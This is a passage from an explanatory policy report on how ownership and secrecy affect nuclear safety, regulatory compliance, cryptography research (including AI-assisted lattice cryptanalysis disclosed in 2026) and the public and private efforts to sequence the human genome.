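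The same calculation could also discourage safety. An owner who loses $1.44 million a day has good reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to put off a precautionary shutdown when the evidence of a problem is ambiguous. The transition to deregulation raised a related concern. According to Meiller (2001), in *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape*, a group led by the engineer Vicki Bier studied the effects of deregulation in aviation, railroads and British nuclear power, and warned in a report for the NRC that the speed of the changes could make safety much harder to manage.

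*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the analysis of output to nearly all the world's nuclear plants and found that competition led to large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. Earlier research had found French reactors more reliable than American ones, and attributed this to standard designs and a single national monopoly that could pass lessons from one site to another. Between 2009 and 2018, however, American reactors were available 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent. Hausman's explanation depends on owners wanting to avoid outages, so her results may not apply in countries where competition did little to reduce outages.

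### The replication dispute

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the evidence on initiating events and identified several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. After they corrected these problems, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

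In *Comment*, a two-page note in the same journal, Hausman (2019) responded to the issues they had raised. The result's heavy dependence on 2008 and 2009 seriously weakens the case for an improvement. Most of the sales took place around 2001, so a steady benefit from new management should have been visible before 2008. The new owners may have needed several years to change how the plants worked, but the result could also be due to chance.

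An insignificant result does not prove that ownership had no effect, and Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made the reactors more dangerous. They also examined only one of Hausman's measures. There is therefore fairly good evidence that competitive owners raised output without an obvious increase in minor safety problems, but much weaker evidence that they made the plants safer.

### Governments that break the rules

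The reactor sales mostly replaced one kind of private owner with another, so they don't show how government owners behave. Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private owners in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), using records kept under two environmental laws. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, and governments owned 89 percent of them.

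Public facilities broke the rules more often on all four measures, after adjustments for differences such as size, state, past violations and local poverty.

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Increase with public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | About 11 percent of facilities a year | 9 percent |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | About 5 percent of facilities a year | 20 percent |
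| Drinking water health violations | 0.15 per utility a year | 14 percent |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 0.69 per utility a year | 29 percent |

The increases are relative, and the absolute differences are often small. Public ownership raised the predicted chance of a high-priority air violation by only about one percentage point. The largest gap was in monitoring violations, which include failing to take water samples or to report results on time. Konisky and Teodoro considered these a better test of management than health violations, which a utility may commit simply because its source water is poor.

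They argue that a private utility can usually recover the cost of meeting a rule through its prices, but the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected officials to raise rates or approve spending, which voters may oppose. A private utility that breaks the rules may also lose customers or investors, while a public agency rarely faces competition or closure.

Regulators' penalties are also weaker against governments. A fine on a city's waterworks falls on the people the regulator is trying to protect. Regulators can't realistically close a city's only water supply, and they may sympathize with managers who are also public servants. Public agencies also have political allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, lost a series of legal fights over environmental rules at its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

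The evidence on punishment is less consistent than the evidence on violations. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined, but only about 1 percent less likely to receive any punishment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Public water utilities were about 3 percentage points less likely to face formal enforcement, but if ownership made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 18 percent of the time (p = .18). Konisky and Teodoro gave this result some weight because they had data on nearly every large water utility. Data that complete leave little sampling error, but chance still affects which violations lead to formal enforcement.

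Governments also tend to take on services that private companies don't want, so a public hospital may have older equipment or less money for reasons unrelated to how its managers behave. Comparing similar facilities and adjusting for local conditions reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro argued that its detailed results broadly agreed with their own.

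Konisky and Teodoro counted breaches of written rules, while Hart and colleagues modeled harm that no contract or rule forbids, so these findings don't refute the model. A public manager could be slower than a private owner to install legally required equipment and still have less reason to seek harmful savings that the law doesn't prohibit.

### Rare accidents and the power to close a plant

Neither study measured the risk of a catastrophe. Missed water samples and high emissions are some evidence of an organization's discipline, but very little evidence of its chance of a disaster. Hausman acknowledged that the risk of a severe nuclear accident matters most but cannot be measured directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer minor events were also less likely to have a major one.

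Data on nuclear incidents and accidents are very scarce. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) puts the worldwide rate of significant events at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year. At that rate, 50 plants would have about one such event in ten years. Even if a new type of owner doubled the risk, a decade of records would probably not reveal it. The Atomic Energy Commission's analysts had the same problem in the 1960s.

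Minor events may also be a poor guide to severe ones. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), improvements made nuclear incidents less frequent but did not significantly change the distribution of losses among the worst ones, so an incident that did occur was about as likely as before to become very costly. If that likelihood stays constant, preventing incidents still reduces the total risk. But an owner could prevent more breakdowns while neglecting backup systems that matter only in an emergency, and Hausman's measures might then improve as the danger grew.

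Hausman's explanation also depends on the NRC. Some faults stop a reactor by themselves, but a plant can run profitably for years with a damaged backup system. The owner then loses revenue only if a regulator finds the damage and can shut the plant down. The liability cap adds to the problem, because the owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. Hausman therefore argued that nuclear plants always need strict safety rules, and that her result might not hold if the rules became weaker.

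Some separate evidence suggests that regulatory scrutiny affects safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors with longer operating license reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. This correlation held after many statistical adjustments, but it may not be causal, because builders who took longer over a license may also have been more careful in other ways.

A regulator's power to close a plant may be less effective against a government owner. Konisky and Teodoro pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business for polluting. Closing one reactor is a much smaller step than abolishing an agency, so the NRC probably has more leverage over a government-owned nuclear plant than an environmental regulator has over a city's only waterworks. But a government utility has no shareholders to bear the loss, and may be able to pass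 the cost on to its customers, as a price-regulated company can.

The threat is also weaker when a plant is about to close anyway. Hausman warned that an owner with no future profits to protect might skip repairs, so the regulator would have to find the neglected equipment through its own inspections.

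## Government limits on cryptography research

Research is harder to supervise than a power plant or a waterworks. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is a test of how far a government can restrict research it doesn't own.

Until the 1970s, signals intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) held most cryptographic expertise, because few companies or private citizens needed codes. These agencies intercept foreign communications and protect their own governments' secrets. Then banks began sending payments between computers, IBM started designing ciphers, and university researchers began publishing their work. Cryptography was not automatically secret by law, as nuclear weapons data was, so the agencies had to find other ways to restrain outsiders.

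### One discovery, made twice

In traditional cryptography, the sender and recipient share a secret key, which they must first exchange safely, for example by courier. A bank that wanted a separate key for every pair of its 1,000 branches would need 499,500 keys. Public-key cryptography removes the need to exchange secrets. Each person has two related keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it.

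James Ellis of GCHQ was the first to see that the recipient of a message could do the work of hiding it without telling the sender any secret. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, traces the idea to an unknown Bell Labs researcher of the Second World War, who had proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient, who knew what the noise was, could subtract it. In 1970 Ellis showed that such encryption was possible in principle, but he couldn't find suitable mathematics. Clifford Cocks, a recent recruit, found some in 1973. His colleague Malcolm Williamson described another method the following January, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974).

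American academics knew nothing of this. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a cumbersome version in 1974. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and a practical method for two strangers to agree on a key, which was essentially the same as Williamson's method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published RSA in 1977, which closely resembles Cocks's method.

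In Diffie and Hellman's method, two people first agree publicly on two numbers, such as 3 and 17. Alice picks a secret number, 4, calculates 3^4 = 81 and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 13. Bob picks 7 and sends her 11, the remainder from 3^7. Alice then raises 11 to the power of 4, Bob raises 13 to the power of 7, and both get a remainder of 4 after dividing by 17, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 3, 17, 13 and 11 must work backward to one of the secret numbers. That is easy here, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no published method makes it practical on an ordinary computer.

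RSA relies on large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. A recipient multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with a public exponent, 3. To send the number 4, someone calculates 4^3 = 64 and transmits the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 4. Anyone who could factor 33 could work out the private exponent, so real keys use enormous primes.

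GCHQ made little use of its discovery. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, the agency hesitated to use the technique because it was unsure that it was foolproof. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that it was secure. Cryptographers usually gain confidence in a method when many capable people try to break it and fail, but GCHQ could ask only a few people to try.

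After RSA was published, outside researchers attacked it, improved it and developed alternatives. One of these, elliptic-curve cryptography, dates from 1985 and needs shorter keys than RSA. Patents limited American companies' use of Diffie and Hellman's method until 1997 and of RSA until 2000, but anyone could study both. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile, calls public-key cryptography and digital signatures the foundation for most of the internet's regularly used security protocols.

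GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key encryption in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British claim. According to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), Ellis had once told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did." Secrecy kept the idea from the public for only six years after Ellis's report, because Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently. It also kept GCHQ from contributing to the research that followed.

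### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, according to an internal history it released in 2009. But the agency had no clear power to suppress work by people who had never seen a secret document.

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from Joseph Meyer about a coming conference. Meyer warned that speakers and the IEEE might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act if they presented papers on cryptography, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). Publishing a paper that foreigners could read might count as exporting a weapon. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) but gave only his home address. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes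 the warning as unofficial.

The letter delayed some work but stopped very little. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for several months while lawyers studied the rules. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman that he could speak but worried about the legal risk to his students, so he presented their papers himself while they stood beside him. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring a license to publish cryptography research would violate the First Amendment.

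Patent law gave the government stronger powers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if a defense agency considers disclosure a danger to national security. In April 1978 it issued two such orders at the NSA's request. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other covered a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. The orders attracted press coverage and protests, and the government lifted both within six months.

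These orders were legally binding, but they applied only to people who sought patents, and most academics published instead. An order could also come too late to keep an invention secret. In 1987 the Army obtained one against Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. The three had already described it at conferences around the world, and officials withdrew the order within weeks, reportedly after the NSA intervened on the inventors' behalf.

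### Voluntary review from 1981

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, tried negotiation. He argued publicly that unrestricted research could help foreign governments protect their messages and show them weaknesses in American codes. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 it recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could request changes, which authors could refuse. Davida dissented, objecting to any such restraint on research.

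Many authors cooperated, and the NSA rarely asked for changes. The arrangement lasted through the 1980s because it put little burden on researchers and spared both sides a court case. But the NSA could hold back only papers whose authors agreed. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who then worked there, on two fast ciphers. Xerox complied, but someone who had received the paper for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

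The government also funded much of the research, which gave it another form of influence. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his work. Adleman feared that the NSA would then control publication and refused the agency's money. After the dispute became public, the foundation offered to fund the work itself.

A separate National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 looked at all scientific communication. According to the National Academies' later summary, the review concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country's technology, and therefore its security.

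### Export controls, Clipper and Bernstein

Export controls worked for longer than any other tool, and the government has since applied them to AI models. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s the government readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and two larger computers to find one such key in eight days. American customers could legally buy stronger products, but many used the weak export version because it was easier to obtain.

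The controls were effective because they applied to large companies that could lose foreign sales. They worked much less well against individuals who gave software away. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen with legal authority. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Each call included a block of data that identified the chip, with a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to check that the block was valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The user's calls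 would still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not decrypt them. Almost nobody outside government bought Clipper telephones, since customers could choose products without a government key, and foreign buyers had no reason to trust a key held by the U.S. government.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a cipher he had written, called Snuffle, but the State Department told him that he needed an arms dealer's license. He sued in 1995 to challenge the export rules. A federal judge ruled the following year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government rewrote its rules in January 2000 to allow exports of strong mass-market encryption after a review, and of most publicly available source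 code after a simple notice. No higher court settled the constitutional question, and no appeals court had settled it for the *Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article either.

The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, online shopping depended on it, and Congress was considering bills to free exports. The commercial case still held after the attacks of September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption shortly afterward, but neither the Bush administration nor his colleagues in Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

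Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for years but did not stop research on it. They also did lasting damage to web security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### What secrecy orders did to wartime invention

The cryptography disputes involved too few secrecy orders to show how such orders affect invention generally. The patent office issued more than 11,000 during the Second World War, which provides a much larger sample. Those orders covered subjects including radar, electronics, synthetic materials and cryptography, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

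In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Gross (2019) used this sudden end as a natural experiment. How long an invention stayed secret depended heavily on when its inventor applied for a patent. An invention from a 1940 application might stay secret for five years, and one from a 1945 application for only a few months. Gross measured follow-on invention by patent citations, as economists did for Bell's free patents. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940.

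The secrecy orders also restricted commercial use of the inventions they covered. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that firms that received the orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. Some firms may have kept inventing in those fields and relied on trade secrets, so a fall in patents doesn't prove an equal fall in research. But trade secrets would also have kept the results from other inventors.

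The policy also had a benefit. According to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, though this doesn't show that they kept it from enemies, who also had spies. In wartime the government was a willing buyer for many of these inventions and most firms accepted the need for secrecy, so peacetime orders would probably meet more resistance and be harder to enforce.

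### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

Inman's argument had some merit, since the NSA knew things about codes that outsiders did not. The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977, shows that the agency could use this knowledge both to protect the public and to keep its own access to encrypted messages.

DES scrambles data in 16 rounds using a set of substitution tables. The NSA worked with IBM on these tables, and IBM kept the reasons for their design secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the difference changes from round to round. It worked well against several ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one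 of DES's designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known of the attack twenty years earlier and had designed the tables to strengthen DES against it.

The critics were right, however, that the key was too short. According to the NSA's internal history, IBM proposed 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so cutting eight bits made a brute-force search 256 times faster. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

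The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency responsible for such standards, ran an open international competition for the replacement and chose a Belgian design in 2000. But it still took the NSA's advice on other standards. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a back door in a random-number generator that NIST had approved, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

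Outsiders can't fully weigh these harms against the intelligence the NSA gained from weak foreign codes, because the agency's successes are among its most closely guarded secrets. However, thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Academies' 1996 committee had access to classified information, and they concluded that it was not essential to the policy debate.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

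By 2026, AI companies had become an important source of cryptographic research. In July, Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

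Its next results concerned the replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 NIST published new standards, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make them efficient but might also help an attacker.

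On 16 November Anthropic shared its findings with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a volunteer panel whose website lists 21 cryptographers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Chris Peikert of Michigan. Anthropic also informed the US government. Rumors spread over the next two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On 30 November the company published four papers, one describing a new quantum attack on structured lattices and three supporting the security of lattice systems.

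CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the panel published the same day, explains that the attack matters for how difficulty grows with size. Researchers had expected the work of breaking these systems to rise almost exponentially with n, the size of each structured component. Under the new attack it rises much more slowly, as n^(c log n), where c depends on the number of components, but it starts from an enormous level. The standards fix n at 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the formula gives 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). If c is more than about 16, the attack needs over 2^1000 steps, and the panel found that the true number is far higher. The standards also gain strength by adding components while n stays the same, so the slower growth with n doesn't directly weaken them.

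The panel expected other researchers to improve the attack soon. It still advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break older systems. The panel also wanted NIST to standardize alternatives based on different mathematics. It asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into attacking each, since a failed attack is useful evidence only if others know how hard someone tried. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

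Anthropic voluntarily showed its work to the government before publication, as private researchers did under the 1981 arrangement. This time, independent cryptographers also saw the work early, and everyone else could check the papers and the panel's reasoning two weeks later.

### Discoveries the government won't describe

By contrast, officials withheld the details of a separate set of findings. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery unrelated to the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse had learned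 of it through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to remove several widely used encryption methods, but allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance doesn't call the listed methods broken, and that none of them is approved for those systems. Experts still treated the list as a clue. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, inferred in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an AI system had probably found a better attack on some elliptic curves but made no progress on factoring. Foreign intelligence agencies could draw the same conclusion, much as Soviet readers learned from a sentence deleted from the Smyth Report.

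There is a good case for temporarily withholding the details of an attack. Replacing encryption in bank networks and hardware takes years, and a published method would help criminals immediately. Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and four other companies backed the call to speed up the transition, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. But withholding even the names of the affected algorithms makes it hard for organizations to know what to replace first. Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the resulting panic could lead to a rushed and expensive upgrade that takes important systems offline. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

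Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and used them, a question only people with classified access can answer. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thought the process favored secrecy and probably didn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He argued that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions. As of 4 December, NIST had promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, but officials still had not named the algorithms at risk.

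## The public and private efforts to sequence the human genome

In the cryptography disputes, governments tried to limit what private researchers published. In the race to sequence the human genome, the public side wanted to publish everything, while a private company restricted access to its data.

The human genome is a full set of human DNA, about 3 billion chemical units called bases. Sequencing it means working out their order. Genes are stretches of DNA that carry instructions for making proteins, and a faulty gene can cause disease, so both biologists and drug companies wanted the sequence.

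The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year public program. Laboratories in six countries took part, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). The US Department of Energy also funded several laboratories. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts the project's cost at $3 billion.

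In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome within three years at a far lower cost than the public project. He planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent a limited number of medically important genes. The two projects' budgets are hard to compare because the public project also mapped the genome, sequenced five other organisms and developed new technology.

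Sequencing machines could read only about 550 bases at a time. The public laboratories cut the genome into pieces of about 170,000 bases and mapped where each piece belonged. They then broke each piece into random fragments, read the fragments and used a computer to put the piece back together. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up the whole genome at once. This saved work, but much of the genome consists of sequences that repeat in many places, so a computer could easily join fragments that did not belong together. To reduce this risk, Celera read both ends of longer fragments, so it knew roughly how far apart the two readings should be.

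### The Bermuda rules and Celera's contracts

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials from the public project met in Bermuda. They agreed that laboratories should put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably within a day, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. American policy since 1992 had allowed laboratories to wait up to six months before releasing data. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led two of the largest laboratories, had shared data daily while sequencing a nematode worm, which had helped laboratories check each other's work and avoid duplicating it. Early publication would also make it harder for anyone to patent raw sequence.

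Some leading scientists objected. Maynard Olson of the University of Washington, who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machines were working properly. Venter, who then ran a nonprofit laboratory, opposed requiring every laboratory to release unreviewed data.

NIH and the Wellcome Trust made rapid release a condition of their grants and also pressed other governments. Germany had promised a group of companies three months' privileged access to its laboratories' data. In March 1997 American officials warned that a country that allowed this was not really taking part in the project, and by 1998 Germany had exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the policy. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that compliance was uneven, and in 1997 some centers released data only every three months. NIH also couldn't forbid patents, because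 American law lets universities patent what they invent with federal money. The project's own laboratories patented a good deal of genetic material, though apparently not raw sequence.

Celera proposed to release its data every three months. When the public project's leaders complained, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). Celera instead released most of its data in February 2001, when it published its draft genome. Anyone could view the sequence for free, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but only if they agreed not to redistribute it.

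Celera used contracts to protect the genes that it had sequenced and the public project had not. According to the economist Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for its database, while universities and nonprofits paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially also had to negotiate a license. Customers knew the public project would sequence all of these genes by 2003, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

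### Did competition speed up the work?

When Celera appeared, the public project was due to finish in 2005. Four months later its leaders moved the date up to the end of 2003 and promised a working draft by 2001. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) says the new plan came from a year and a half of consultation, most of which took place before Celera existed. BioCentury's *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998) acknowledges the long review but says the timing suggests a response to private rivals.

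Celera had more influence on later changes. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and in 1999 the project concentrated its human sequencing in five centers, which adopted the same new machines as Celera. The project completed a rough draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*. It completed the full sequence in April 2003, about eight months before the deadline set in 1998. Better machines would have sped up some of this work even without Celera. Competition probably affected the draft most, because the project made the draft its immediate priority after Celera appeared.

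Celera's entry also forced the leaders of the public project to justify it. At a hearing in June 1998, members of a House committee asked whether the private effort made the federal one redundant. Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project, answered that Celera's promises to release data were not binding and that its stockholders might change their minds. He also said that only the public project was committed to closing all the gaps in the sequence.

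The public laboratories, however, accepted a draft with more gaps so that they could publish sooner. Venter complained in 2000 that their data were mostly short fragments in roughly known positions, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project on track for June*. These defects were largely temporary, because the public laboratories kept working toward a standard of at most one error in 10,000 bases, while Celera stopped sequencing in 2001. Scientists did not close the last gaps until 2022.

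Under pressure from the White House, the public project and Celera announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000 (yourgenome, *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*). They published them in February 2001 and soon argued over whether Celera's draft was independent, since Celera had downloaded the public sequence and combined it with its own data. The public project could not do the same with Celera's data because Celera's terms prohibited redistribution.

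In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston objected to how Celera had used the public data. Celera had cut the data into evenly spaced, overlapping segments that covered each stretch twice. Random fragments that cover a genome twice on average miss about 14 percent (e^−2) of it, but evenly spaced ones miss nothing. Waterston and colleagues tested the effect on one finished chromosome. When a computer rebuilt it from evenly spaced segments, half the sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With random fragments, the figure was only 11,000, even when they covered the chromosome five times. Celera's method had therefore preserved much of the public project's assembly.

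Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that the real public data were much rougher than a finished chromosome. When they repeated the test with the public data for the whole genome and allowed for errors, the figure for the same chromosome fell to about 20,000. They argued that Celera's 27 million paired readings had determined the order of the pieces, and that the public draft had an ordering mistake about every 70,000 bases.

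Celera's data clearly improved on the public draft, but its 2001 paper included no assembly made from those data alone, so it could not show that the company's method worked unaided. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of the paper's assemblies was a "pure" test. Celera scientists later reported an assembly of the company's own data in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004).

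### What happened to research on Celera's genes

Williams used the two data policies to test whether restricting access to a discovery holds back later research. Of the 27,882 genes known when she did her study, Celera had held 1,682 under its contracts for up to two years. She compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year Celera released its draft.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes | Gap after adjusting for earlier research |
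|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Possible or proven link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 16 points |
| Proven link to a trait or disease | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3% | 5.4% | 1.4 points |

The unadjusted figures exaggerate the effect of Celera's contracts. Some public laboratories had deliberately sequenced genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising ones. Once Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank by more than half.

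She then followed the same genes over time, so that lasting differences between genes could not affect the result. In simplified form, her equation was:

Research on a gene in a given year = gene effect + year effect + β × Celera

"Celera" equals 1 while only Celera had sequenced the gene and 0 once the public project had also sequenced it. The gene effect accounts for permanent differences between genes, such as medical importance, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all genes, such as more funding. β is the change associated with Celera's control. Williams estimated that this control reduced publications by 0.11 per gene per year, or 45 percent of the average, and reduced the chance that a gene had a possible or proven link to a trait by 8.3 percentage points, or 22 percent of the average.

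Williams's last test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes came first. The number of publications per year on the two groups soon converged, but scientists still knew less about the 2003 group years later. An extra year under Celera's contracts seems to have set research back by about a year, which scientists never made up. Williams put the overall reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30 percent, although her individual estimates vary more widely.

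It is less obvious why Celera's contracts would have discouraged academics, who could use the data for free. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies usually negotiated a license after they had already spent money on a product, when Celera was in a strong position to demand a high price. Some researchers may have switched to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller than these figures suggest.

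Williams compared what happened with a world in which Celera had sequenced the same genes and given them away. She warned that this comparison does not measure the overall value of Celera's entry. Without Celera, many of those genes might have remained unsequenced until 2002 or 2003, and the public project might have moved more slowly on all the others. Her results support paying a company to release its data more than they support keeping companies out. For example, a government could have bought Celera's rights and made the genes public at once.

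Gene patents do not seem to have had the same effect. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) used records of successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents on genes made no important difference to later research or investment. It also found that patented genes had looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison with unpatented genes would be misleading. The most likely reason for the different results is that patents disclose the sequence, whereas Celera's contracts controlled access to it. Patents can still matter in other fields, as the compulsory licensing of Bell's inventions showed.

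### A fixed share of the budget for ethics

In October 1988 James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome program, announced that part of its budget would pay for research on how the project might affect society. The history of eugenics and forced sterilization made this an obvious concern, and people feared that insurers and employers would use genetic tests to reject them. The program became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Its share of NIH's genome budget began at 3 percent and rose to 5 percent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum. The Department of Energy set aside 3 percent of its genome budget.

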